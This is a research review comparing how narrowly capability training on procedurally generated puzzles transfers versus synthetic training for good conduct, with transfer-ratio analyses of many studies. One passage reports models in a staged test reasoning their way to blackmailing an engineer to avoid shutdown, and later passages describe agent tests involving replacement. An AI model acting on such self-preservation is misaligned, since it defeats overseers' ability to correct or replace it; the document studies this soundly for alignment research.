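# What narrow synthetic training for capabilities predicts about synthetic training for alignment

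## What are the two kinds of training data, and what counts as transfer?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large number of examples. People wrote most of them, but developers now also use synthetic data, which other programs or models generate. Developers use some of this data to make a model better at a kind of task, and some to give it a general way of behaving, such as honesty. Models trained on computer-generated tasks have often improved greatly on those tasks and little on others, which raises the question of whether training for good conduct will be just as narrow.

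An example of the task data is a puzzle about an island where sages always tell the truth and fools always lie. Zoey says Riley is a fool. Riley says at least one of the two is a sage. If Zoey were a sage, Riley would be a fool who had told the truth, which is impossible, so Zoey is the fool and Riley is the sage. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) presents a library of more than 100 programs that write tasks like this one and check the answers. Each run of the island program gives a new puzzle, and raising its settings for the number of people and the complexity of their statements makes the puzzles harder. This method, called procedural generation, provides an unlimited supply of tasks.

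The conduct data looks different. In one conversation, the security architect of a regional power grid asks an AI assistant about a safety rule that requires staff to approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10% of the network. The rule exists because an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers have begun to exploit the delay while staff decide, and the architect wants to know how far to raise the limit. The assistant declines to pick a number and says that the grid's operations staff, its executives and perhaps its regulators should decide. It asks what went wrong in the earlier accident and suggests letting the software act without approval only where a measure is easy to reverse.

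A model wrote both sides of that conversation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses it to illustrate "difficult advice" data, in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. No program can mark the assistant's reply right or wrong, so its quality depends on a written standard and on the model that revised the reply to fit that standard.

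In both cases the developer wants the model to learn something more general than the example. Few people need help with puzzles about islands of sages and fools, but the developer hopes that training on them will improve the model's deduction in general. Likewise, the grid conversation is meant to teach the model to respect human oversight and weigh reasons carefully in situations unrelated to electricity.

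### Where the data enters training

Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) throughout an enormous body of text, and training slightly adjusts its numerical weights in response to each error. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes pretraining as the stage in which models acquire their general capabilities.

Midtraining has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training, the stage that turns the model into an assistant. Midtraining data is usually more specialised than pretraining data, with extra code or mathematics for instance, and developers mix it with general text. The phase is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training.

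In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a post-training method, the developer supplies a prompt and a good response, and training makes the model more likely to produce that response, token by token. The grid conversation fits this method well because the architect's message can serve as the prompt and the assistant's reply as the response.

In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the better scores. This requires no example responses for the model to copy. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, explain that common RL algorithms learn by comparing attempts at the same task. The model therefore learns nothing from a puzzle it always solves or never solves. Adjustable puzzles are useful partly because a developer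 can keep their difficulty between those extremes.

Synthetic document training uses the same format as pretraining. A model writes articles, stories or podcast transcripts about how an AI behaves, and the model being trained predicts them token by token like any other text. The documents need not include a user or an assistant. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) calls this mechanically equivalent to midtraining. The difference is that these documents are meant to change what the model believes or expects, often about itself.

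A constitution, or model spec, is a developer's written description of how its model should think and behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is the one Anthropic uses for its Claude models. It is both a standard for judging training data and a source of it. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the document to make several kinds of synthetic data: texts that explain the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, replies that fit it, and rankings of possible replies. This report's grid example belongs with the conversations and replies.

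The type of data and the method of training are separate choices. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, have used the same conduct prompts with both RL and SFT. But puzzle studies tend to use RL, while many conduct studies use SFT or documents. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of one model on the same mathematics problems by RL and by SFT, and the RL copy kept its other abilities far better. A difference between puzzle results and conduct results may therefore come mostly from the training method rather than the subject matter.

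### Skill and disposition

A skill is something a model can do when the task requires it. A disposition is a tendency to act a certain way across many situations, including those where nobody asks for that behavior and it has disadvantages. *PropensityBench*, a safety benchmark, makes the same distinction between what a model can do and what it would do.

A model can correctly identify a harmful act and still carry it out in the same response. Kutasov and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of models that blackmailed an engineer in a staged test to avoid a shutdown. In that reasoning, the model writes that using private information as leverage could count as blackmail, then writes that its goal is important enough to go ahead. Since it could already classify the act correctly, more practice in classifying such acts would not obviously have helped.

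*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction precise by writing the probability of a behaviour as p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour, π stands for features of the situation and θ for properties of the system. For a capability, the features that matter are demands, such as how many digits the numbers have or how many steps the solution takes. For a propensity, they are incentives, such as a goal that honesty would frustrate or signs that nobody is watching. Capabilities and propensities are both dispositions in the philosophical sense, because both concern what a system would do under given conditions. The everyday sense of "disposition" covers only propensities, and it is the useful one for comparing the two kinds of training.

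Skills and dispositions therefore need different tests. An examiner tests a skill by making the problem harder, and a disposition by giving the model a stronger reason to misbehave. One correct solution to a hard puzzle is decent evidence of skill because luck rarely produces it, but one honest answer is poor evidence of honesty, particularly if the model had nothing to gain by lying. Temptation is also harder to measure. The island program has a difficulty setting, but there is no agreed unit for temptation, and Voudouris and colleagues point out that researchers do not yet know which cues most strongly bring out deception.

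Researchers can also ask a model what it would do. *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026) converts established assessments into situational judgment tests and compares the models' answers with human consensus. Such tests can cover many situations with little effort. But a model gives up nothing by choosing the right course in a described situation, so the results need checking against its conduct when something is at stake.

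### Degrees of out-of-distribution

Researchers call a test "out-of-distribution" when it differs from the training data, but the label doesn't indicate how much it differs or in what respect. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks. If the network trains on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is new but falls between the training examples. A six-tined fork falls outside their range in number of tines, and a two-tined wooden fork lit from an odd angle does so in material and lighting as well.

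We can build a similar series from the grid conversation. Suppose a model has trained on many such conversations, all about electricity networks, in which the assistant protects the rule that people must approve risky actions.

- New instance: another grid engineer asks about another limit, with a different accident behind it.
- Harder instance: an attack is under way, the people who could approve a response are not answering, and the engineer argues well.
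- New topic: a hospital pharmacist asks about skipping the second signature on urgent drug orders.
- New format: nobody asks for advice. The model is operating the grid's software itself, and the approval rule is one line in a long set of documents.
- New stakes: obeying the rule now means that the model fails at its assigned goal, or that the company replaces it with another system.

The order is only approximate, since a model might handle the pharmacist case easily and still give way to the persuasive engineer. Harder instances are also easier to define for puzzles than for conduct because, as explained above, there is no parameter that sets how strong a temptation is.

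Real tests often change several things at once. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on short conversations and then tested them as email agents facing replacement. They list three differences between training and test: the agent works with tools over a long context, it discovers the chance to misbehave instead of reading a description of it, and it must accept its own replacement if it refuses to misbehave. Good conduct in such a test is stronger evidence of transfer than good conduct with a new grid engineer, but bad conduct is harder to interpret because any of the three changes could be responsible.

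Transfer is easier to judge with a series of tests that get progressively less like the training data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests models on multiple-choice questions close to the training documents, then in chat, then on tasks with tools. The documents had a clear effect on tests close to the training data but no consistent effect on tests further from it. Reporting only the first or only the last test would have given a misleading picture of the models.

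### The transfer ratio

A rough common yardstick makes it easier to compare such results. Held-in gain is improvement on the kind of task that the model trained on, and held-out gain is improvement on a kind that it did not train on. The transfer ratio divides one by the other:

Transfer ratio = (held-out score after − held-out score before) ÷ (held-in score after − held-in score before)

On tests that count misconduct, a fall in the rate is the gain. Two invented cases show the arithmetic:

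| Training data | Held-in score | Held-out score | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island puzzles | 30% → 80% | Number puzzles: 50% → 55% | 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1 |
| Grid conversations | 40% → 90% | Hospital conversations: 60% → 80% | 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4 |

A ratio of 1 means that the untrained tasks gained as many points as the trained ones, and a ratio of 0 means no transfer. If the score on the trained tasks rose, a negative ratio means that training lowered the score on the untrained ones.

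One of the serious weaknesses of this measure is that a model may score near the maximum before training. Stojanovski and colleagues report an arithmetic test on which their model scored 89.7% before their training, so no method could have added much more than 10 points. On a held-out test like that, transfer looks small however much the model has learned. Many conduct tests have the same problem, because current models already behave well on them.

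Small held-in gains, by contrast, inflate the ratio. The Transferability Index of Huan and colleagues, a similar published measure, shows how large the distortion can be. They express each benchmark's gain as a fraction of its starting score, average those fractions within each group of benchmarks, divide the average for other subjects by the average for mathematics, and multiply by 100. One SFT model's average mathematics score rose only from 27.7 to 32.3, yet its index for other reasoning tasks was +741.5. The RL model's average mathematics score reached 53.8, and its index was +79.6. Most of the SFT model's index came from one planning benchmark, ACPBench, where its score rose from a very low 10.7 to 69.3. Without ACPBench, the same published scores give an index of about −25 for the SFT model and about +15 for the RL model, which reverses their order.

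The scales also differ. A ten-point gain in accuracy on island puzzles and a ten-point fall in blackmail have no common unit, and the fall in blackmail depends heavily on how tempting the test's designers made it. So a ratio of 0.4 for conduct and 0.1 for puzzles would not show that conduct transfers four times as well. Document training adds another difficulty, because a model trained on stories about a well-behaved AI has no obvious held-in test. The test could measure recall of the stories, answers to questions about the constitution, or conduct in scenes like the ones described, and each choice gives a different ratio.

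The ratio also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two base models on the same mathematics problems and found that the models' scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. The ratio is safest when used for large contrasts within one experiment, with the raw scores beside it.

### Why narrowness would matter

When training on a puzzle skill teaches only that skill, the main loss is money. The developer can notice that the model is still poor at another task and build training data for that too. Bad conduct is harder to fix this way, because the developer may not know which situation the training data is missing until a model has already behaved badly in it. Kutasov and colleagues write that they "can't enumerate and train on every possible scenario" in which Claude could do wrong. Askell and colleagues similarly note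 that rules often fail to anticipate every situation, which is part of why they prefer to explain values and cultivate judgment.

Explanation is also meant to resolve an ambiguity in the examples. Li and colleagues trained models to prefer certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Those choices could reflect a taste for affordable things, a taste for American things, or just an opinion about cheese. Similarly, the reply in the grid conversation could reflect respect for human approval, caution about electricity, or a habit of not naming numbers. Each would produce the same reply in training, so only a test that differs enough from the training examples can distinguish them.

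The puzzle evidence suggests that a model may well learn one of the narrower lessons. Askell and colleagues think instead that even quite narrow training often changes a model's broader understanding of what it is. For example, a rule about always recommending professional help could teach it to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. If they are right, the danger in conduct training is more that the model will apply a wrong lesson broadly than that it will apply what it learns too narrowly.

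## Do procedurally generated tasks teach only narrow skills?

Procedurally generated tasks mostly teach narrow skills, at least in the small models researchers have tested, though there are some large exceptions. Several groups published transfer experiments in 2025 and 2026, mostly on models with 7 billion parameters (numerical weights) or fewer.

### Agents trained in one simulated world

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, ran the most direct test. They used RL to train language models as agents, which act step by step and read the result of each action. They trained each agent in one of five text environments, then tested it in all five. In WebShop the agent buys products on a simulated shopping site, in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine, in TextCraft it crafts items from Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and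 in BabyAI it finds objects in a grid of rooms.

Some of these tasks are not strictly procedurally generated. The training sets were fixed, with 444 to 4,000 tasks each, and the SearchQA questions come from an existing dataset. But like the puzzle generators, each environment has a small set of possible actions and a program that scores the result.

Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 28.59 on WebShop. After training there it scored 86.50, a held-in gain of 57.91 points, while its average gain in the other four environments was 4.75. The transfer ratio is therefore about 0.08, or less than one point elsewhere for every ten points on the shopping site. The ratios for all five agents follow from the published gains:

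| Training environment | Held-in gain | Average held-out gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.91 | +4.75 | 0.08 |
| SearchQA | +14.93 | +5.91 | 0.40 |
| TextCraft | +47.25 | +6.65 | 0.14 |
| ALFWorld | +65.44 | +3.13 | 0.05 |
| BabyAI | +21.79 | −3.23 | −0.15 |

SearchQA has by far the highest ratio, mainly because training on SearchQA didn't help much with SearchQA itself. The agent trained there gained only about one point more in the other environments than the WebShop agent did. The TextCraft agent gained the most in other environments, but its ratio was only 0.14.

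The individual results behind the averages also vary widely. SearchQA training raised the WebShop score by 18.48 points and lowered the ALFWorld score by 9.81. Xi and colleagues attribute the WebShop gain to the similarity between the two environments, which both involve searching. In one of their examples, the untrained model pasted its entire instruction into the shop's search bar, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and picked the right item.

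BabyAI training cut the WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. The average change in held-out scores was negative only because of this drop, since the other three scores rose by 1.80 points on average. Xi and colleagues think that the agent came to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. This may be part of the explanation, but the same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36 and lowered its ALFWorld score from 13.19 to 4.50. So we can't predict even the direction of the effect from the training environment alone.

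Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. The BabyAI test has only 90 tasks and the TextCraft test 100, so a few tasks can move an average by several points. The 18-point fall on WebShop, which has 200 tasks, is much less likely to be noise.

Skills transferred very well within a single environment. When the 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score rose from 44.1 to 88.1 on easy tasks and from 17.4 to 77.5 on hard ones, so the gain on hard tasks was about 1.4 times the gain on easy ones. The agent had learned how the shop works, which helps with any purchase in that shop but with little outside it.

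### Logic, puzzles and mathematics

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, ran a similar experiment with problems that need a single answer. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model with no post-training, and used RL on 5,000 examples from one subject at a time. The logic examples were island puzzles like the one about Zoey and Riley, and the puzzle examples covered 36 other types of generated problem. The table shows the change in each test score, in percentage points. MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

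| Training data | Logic test | Puzzle test | GPQA | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +76.56 | +3.39 | +13.38 | +24.2 |
| Puzzles | +12.76 | +26.73 | +18.54 | +18.2 |
| Mathematics | +9.01 | +3.80 | +8.95 | +25.7 |
| Science | +3.63 | +2.31 | +27.28 | +20.8 |

Logic training raised the logic score from 21.14% to 97.70%, but the puzzle score only from 2.82% to 6.21%. The transfer ratio was 0.04, even though both tasks are generated reasoning problems and one might expect them to be similar.

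In the mathematics column, by contrast, all four kinds of training raised the MATH500 score by 18 to 26 points, and training on island puzzles helped almost as much as training on mathematics problems. For the same trained model, the ratio from logic to mathematics is 0.32, about seven times the ratio from logic to puzzles. Running only one of those two tests would have given the wrong idea of how narrow the training was.

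Puzzles about liars probably didn't teach the model algebra. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen so much mathematics in pretraining that RL on almost any subject could bring it out. The GPQA gains are more suspect. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, but the model scored only about 10% before RL. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, and learning to give one would raise its score even if it learned no science. After training on mathematics or logic, the model still scored below 25%.

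The paper's scores are also inconsistent. In a later comparison, the model trained only on logic scores 88.1% on the logic test instead of 97.70%, and the one trained only on mathematics scores 82.8% on MATH500 instead of 66.3%. The large contrasts still hold, but differences of two or three points are weak evidence.

Training on one subject could also reduce performance on another. A model trained on science scored 38.3% on GPQA, and further training on mathematics lowered its score to 25.4%. When Yang and colleagues mixed mathematics, science and logic in a single run, the model scored 40.0% on GPQA and 95.37% on logic. The drop therefore came from the order of training rather than a basic conflict between the subjects.

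Two studies of even smaller models also point towards narrowness. *Reasoning Core* (2026) describes training a 360-million-parameter model on one procedural task at a time, using 95 tasks from the REASONING GYM library, and testing it on BBH, a varied collection of hard reasoning problems. The tasks the model mastered transferred no better than the others. The strongest transfer came from tasks it had partly learned, and grid and board tasks transferred badly. One possible reason is that a model can master a task by learning the small range of answers it allows. But this model was very weak, and it scored close to zero on 45 of the 95 tasks even after training on them.

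*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on games with RL and examined their internal representations during training. Scores rose sharply, but the paper concluded that the models had become better at exploiting what was already in the input and had not learned to reason beyond it.

### Wider transfer from generated tasks

Stojanovski and colleagues, who created the library, report much more transfer. They designed REASONING GYM to discourage narrow solutions. Users can adjust a problem's difficulty, its structure (such as proof depth) and its style (such as variable names). The team also preferred tasks with many possible answers, so that a model can't earn much reward by guessing.

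Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, was trained on one category of tasks at a time, then tested on an unfamiliar task from the same category. Its score rose by 11.7 points for algebra but only 2.0 for cognition, which includes pattern and sequence problems. For games, its score rose from zero to 3.3%, or fewer than two problems in a test of 50.

Gains in other categories were often larger. Training on algorithmic tasks, such as sorting numbers or spelling words backwards, raised the algebra score from 23.83% to 52.89% and the geometry score from 0.83% to 23.17%. Training on logic raised the cognition score by 13.3 points and the graph score by 9.1. Of the 16 published results for training on one category and testing on another, 13 show a gain. Among the other three, the games score fell slightly after logic training, and the score on ARC-style tasks, in which the model works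 out a rule from example grids, fell from 6.49% to 4.18% after algebra training and to 4.26% after games training.

These numbers are good evidence that the effects of training spread to other tasks, but weaker evidence that reasoning skills do. Training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 points, although the model hardly improved at games. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that it learned to handle constraints, which is also useful in algebra. But the model gained little game skill that it could carry over, so it seems at least as likely that it got better in general at working through problems and presenting its answers. The geometry score also started so close to zero that some of the gain may have come from giving answers in a form that the checking program accepts. The paper doesn't give gains on the trained tasks in a comparable form, so we can't calculate a transfer ratio.

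Tests from outside the library are more convincing because other people wrote them. After training on the library's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks, the Qwen model's score on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, rose from 48.5% to 58.2%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model of similar size from Meta, went from 45.1% to 46.2% after similar training. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so Llama's gain could easily be chance. Both models gained half a point on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, which is well within the error. The Qwen result on MATH is also less convincing because Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the reward is unrelated to correct answers.

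Stojanovski and colleagues also tested the leading models of early 2025. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 63.5% on the library's harder settings. Later frontier models are far more capable, so these scores are out of date.

Games also did better in a more recent comparison. *GlyphBench* (2026) used the same RL recipe to train copies of a model on 100 games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems, and tested them on 31 REASONING GYM tasks. The games copy did best on algebra, ARC, games and graphs, and the mathematics copy did best on cognition and geometry. This shows that game training can carry over to other reasoning tasks, but the comparison is a little biased against mathematics training, because a hundred games can provide far more variety than a hundred fixed problems and the test tasks are themselves procedurally generated.

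### From puzzles to olympiad mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, used no mathematics problems in post-training. They trained OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on four kinds of grid-based logic puzzle. The model first imitated correct solutions written by DeepSeek Reasoner, a stronger model. They then trained the resulting model on the same puzzles with either ordinary RL or RL that added a bonus for correct solutions using unusual reasoning.

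The main test was OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, and the main measure was pass@32, the share of problems the model gets right at least once in 32 attempts. Pass@32 rose from 16% to 23% after imitation, and then to 29% with ordinary RL or 36% with the bonus. Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right, rose only from 1.5% to 3.2% with the bonus.

Counting correct attempts reconciles the two measures. Each model made 32 attempts at each of 100 problems, or 3,200 in all. The original model got about 48 right, across 16 problems, and the final model got about 102 right, across 36. Both averaged roughly three correct attempts per solved problem. Training more than doubled the number of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, but the model remained about as unreliable on the problems it solved.

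Pass@32 is a sensible measure of what Maniparambil and colleagues wanted to know, which was whether training lets a model solve problems it could not solve at all before. It matters in practice when someone can check the answers, as a program can for many mathematics problems. It doesn't show that the model would usually be right, or that the reasoning behind a correct answer was sound. With 100 problems, chance also affects the results. The model with the bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinary RL model missed, but the totals imply that it also missed 9 that the ordinary model solved. With so many differences in both directions, the net difference of seven could well be luck. The rise from 16 to 36 is less likely to be.

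Most of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) came from the imitation stage. On AIME25, a somewhat easier competition test, pass@1 rose from 9.4% to 27.0% after imitation and to 29.6% after ordinary RL. The average score on the four kinds of puzzle rose from zero to about 32% after imitation and about 64% after RL. The transfer ratio is therefore roughly 0.54 for imitation and 0.08 for RL, and the RL ratio is the same as the WebShop agent's.

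DeepSeek Reasoner is good at much more than puzzles, and its solutions are full of planning, checking and changes of approach. After learning to imitate them, the model also checked its work on the olympiad problems, about four times per solution, where before it had hardly checked at all. It learned this way of working from the stronger model's solutions to the puzzles. A puzzle generator that supplies only questions and correct answers would not have taught it.

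### From invented people to real documents

*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that generated tasks can teach something useful outside puzzles. Multi-hop questions require the reader to combine several facts. One of the paper's generators, PhantomWiki, generates a fictional world of 25 people, a short article about each, and questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" Because the facts are all fictional, memorizing them can't improve a model's answers to real questions.

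After RL on 10,000 such questions, the small model Qwen3-0.6B scored 56% to 131% higher on five sets of questions based mostly on real Wikipedia text, though these are relative gains from low starting scores. Training on family trees, arithmetic word problems and island puzzles also helped the small models. In the study by Yang and colleagues, training on that last kind of puzzle did little for performance on other puzzles, but here it helped with questions about documents.

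We can calculate a transfer ratio for some of the arithmetic results. Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on generated word problems rose from 2% to 65%, and its score on HotpotQA, one of the question sets, rose from 0.36 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing the second gain by the first gives a ratio of about 0.2. For the larger Qwen3-1.7B, the ratio was about 0.1. These ratios are only approximate because they compare accuracy with a score for overlap with the correct answer.

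The training method made a big difference. Kabra and colleagues also used SFT to train the same two models on worked solutions to the word problems. The smaller model then scored 77% on those problems, better than with RL, but only 0.40 on HotpotQA, and the larger model's HotpotQA score fell slightly. This agrees with what Huan and colleagues found for mathematics but differs from the result of Maniparambil and colleagues, whose model imitated a stronger model's reasoning instead of solution steps filled in from a template.

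Kabra and colleagues also tested whether their models had only learned to format answers. They trained copies with a reward for putting any answer, right or wrong, in the correct tags. This reward alone raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on HotpotQA from 0.02 to 0.43, so much of its apparent transfer was formatting. Qwen3-0.6B rose only from 0.36 to 0.38, so formatting doesn't explain most of its gain. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 to 0.64, more than half of the way to the 0.67 it reached after training on word problems. The paper's conclusion that formatting explains none of the gain in the Qwen3 models is therefore too strong for Qwen3-1.7B.

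Transfer was less consistent in models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, which already did well on the real questions before training. Kabra and colleagues had to train these models with less favourable settings because of limited memory, so we can't tell whether size was the cause. Real questions were also better training data than generated ones on every benchmark where they compared the two. Generated questions are useful because they cost almost nothing, so a developer with plenty of real ones would have less reason to use them.

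### What "narrow" fairly means

Models trained on procedurally generated tasks can learn more than the particular tasks in their training data. Agents trained on easy purchases could make hard ones, and models trained on invented families answered questions about real people. But most of the improvement is usually on the kind of task in the training data. Where a transfer ratio can be calculated, it is most often between 0 and 0.2, and several of the higher ratios have another explanation, such as a small held-in gain or a model that had not yet learned to give usable answers.

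The effects outside the training tasks also vary with the model and the test, and they don't clearly depend on how similar the tasks are. Some are harmful, as when training in a grid world made one agent much worse at shopping. A developer who sees a high score on the training tasks therefore knows very little about how the model will do on a new kind of task, including whether training helped or hurt.

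It is uncertain how far this holds for the largest models. Leading developers train much bigger models on many kinds of task at once, and none of these experiments reproduces that combination of scale and variety. Kabra and colleagues saw weaker transfer in their larger models, which suggests that more capable models gain less from generated puzzles, but two models trained under poor conditions are weak evidence.

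## What decides whether a trained skill carries over?

An agent that learned to shop in a simulated store improved little at other tasks, while a small model that practised on invented people got better at questions about real ones. The apparent similarity between two tasks doesn't fully explain such differences. Other experiments have varied one possible cause at a time, and this section begins with the way of reasoning that the model learns.

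### The way of reasoning

A model can learn a good method and use it reliably on familiar problems, but drop it when the problems change. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) showed this with functions that turn one string of digits into another. The model sees a function's code and an output, and has to find inputs that produce that output.

One of these functions replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next digit, and the last digit with the difference between it and the first. Suppose the output is 22 and the model must find three inputs. It can call the input digits a and b and work out that both output digits equal |a − b|, so any two digits that differ by 2 will work, such as 20, 31 and 42. Pang and Wang call this derivation. The alternative is enumeration, guessing whole strings and checking each one. For example, 00 gives 00, 01 gives 11, and 02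 gives 22.

Guessing works here because 16 of the 100 two-digit strings are correct. But each extra digit multiplies the number of candidates by ten, so a ten-digit string has ten billion.

Pang and Wang used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18 functions, with four- to six-digit outputs and two inputs to find. On six new functions of the same kind, the model scored about 90% and used derivation in 85% of its answers. It still scored above 80% when it had to find three to six inputs. But on functions whose outputs differ in length from their inputs, it scored only 6% and used derivation in 48% of its answers. In most failures, the model got stuck in a long loop of guesses until it reached the answer length limit.

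They then trained another copy with half of the tasks replaced by functions that have exactly one correct input. One function reverses the input and adds 1 to each digit, so the output 352 can only come from 142. These tasks are less like the test, which asks for several inputs, and not clearly harder. Yet over three runs of each kind, average accuracy on the length-changing functions was 21.7% with the one-answer tasks and 5.3% without them. The share of derivation was 93% with them and 48% without. Adding more functions with several correct inputs did not help, so the larger number of functions doesn't explain the improvement.

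Pang and Wang's explanation uses the amount of information that a solver has to find:

D = log₂(number of candidate answers ÷ number of correct answers)

For the output 22, 16 of the 100 two-digit strings are correct, so D is log₂(100 ÷ 16), or about 2.6 bits. Writing down |a − b| = 2 supplies all 2.6 bits in one step, while rejecting one wrong guess supplies about 0.01 bits. If only one string were correct, D would be 6.6 bits and a lucky guess would be much less likely. RL scores only the final answer, but on average it strengthens the steps that made success more likely. When only one answer is correct, those are nearly always derivation steps. A shorter length limit and a ban on certain digits also made guessing less useful, and both increased derivation.

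Using the right method did not guarantee a correct answer. When one-answer tasks made up three quarters of the training data instead of half, the model used derivation even more often but was less accurate, because it made more mistakes in carrying the method out. Even with the best mixture, the model failed to solve most of the length-changing problems. The result comes from only one model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27% on the basic task, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 98% after 20 training steps, so Pang and Wang studied neither further. We therefore don't know how often more capable models lose a method in this way.

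The evidence that the better method helped with ordinary mathematics is weak. The model trained on one-answer tasks averaged 39.8% across six benchmarks, compared with 35.9% for the other trained model and 35.1% before training. But three of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 questions each, and a difference of seven questions across those three benchmarks accounts for 3.5 of the 3.9 points between the trained models.

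Training on a broader set of generated mathematics problems shows a similar limit. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues) trained Qwen models on problems from fixed templates and tested them on three kinds of new problem. The models improved notably on harder versions of the same problem, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure instead of an eight-sided one. They improved much less on problems that combine two separately learned skills, and hardly at all on problems that need a different strategy.

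### The richness of the tasks

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ScaleLogic, a logic puzzle generator that controls separately how many steps a proof needs and which kinds of rule it uses. Each puzzle lists facts, rules and four possible conclusions, only one of which follows. To make the other three fail, the generator removes or reverses one statement in each of their proofs. The words are invented, so general knowledge doesn't help.

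Wang and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B with RL on five versions of the logic, each of which added a kind of rule to the previous one, and tested them on eight mathematics and science benchmarks. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points, after training on proofs up to 12 steps deep (16 for the simplest logic).

| Rules | Example | Gain on the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
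| If–then | If Alice is a cat, Alice is a mammal | +0.49 |
| Adds "and" | If Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, Alice is a mammal | +2.04 |
| Adds "not" | If Alice is a mammal, Alice is not a bird | +2.31 |
| Adds "or" | If Alice is a pet, Alice is a cat or a dog | +4.90 |
| Adds "for all" | Anyone who is a cat is a mammal | +8.10 |

This comparison exaggerates the effect of richness because the amount of training also varied. Each model trained until it reached 90% on its own puzzles, which took 12 steps for the simplest logic and about 280 for the richest, going by the study's fitted curve. Richness still made a large difference when the models had each trained for roughly 100 steps, with gains of +2.32 for the simplest logic and +6.33 for the richest.

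More training on the simple logic would probably not have closed the gap. Scores for the two simplest versions rose from 49.4% to about 52% and then levelled off, while the score for the richest version was still rising at 60.1%. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, gained 9.6 points from the richest logic, nearly as much as the smaller model. This is some evidence against the idea that larger models benefit much less from generated puzzles.

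The transfer ratio was still low. In the 98-step run on the richest logic, the puzzle score rose from 34.4% to 90.3% while the benchmark score rose by 6 points, a ratio of 0.11. But the benchmarks look nothing like the puzzles, and a gain of that size on them is useful.

### What pretraining supplied

RL learns nothing from tasks that a model never solves, so pretraining has to supply some ability for it to build on. Testing how much is needed is hard because nobody knows exactly what is in most models' pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, got around this by pretraining small models entirely on generated arithmetic problems.

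The same calculation can appear in different stories, such as ones about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The researchers first trained the models on one kind of story with problems of 2 to 20 operations, and on a second kind with problems of only two operations. They varied how common the second kind was. RL then used both kinds equally, at every length.

RL failed to teach the models to solve problems set in the second kind of story when that kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, RL worked well, even on problems with 20 operations. Pretraining had supplied only the simplest pieces, and RL taught the models to combine them. Because the RL data included the second kind of story, this tested whether RL could teach the skill, not whether the skill transferred to an unpractised setting. The result still matters for transfer, because a model that can't learn from direct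 practice in a setting is unlikely to benefit there from practice elsewhere.

In another experiment, the models had seen only problems of up to 10 operations in pretraining. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which they could occasionally solve, also helped them solve problems of 15 to 20. On problems of up to 10 operations, RL made the models more reliable but did not increase the share they could solve at least once in 128 attempts.

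These models had only 100 million parameters and were trained only on arithmetic, so the 1% threshold is weak evidence about commercial models. More generally, the same RL data can succeed or fail depending on the model's earlier training.

### Bringing out what the model already has

Sometimes training improves a score without teaching the skill. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and rewarded its answers at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from them.

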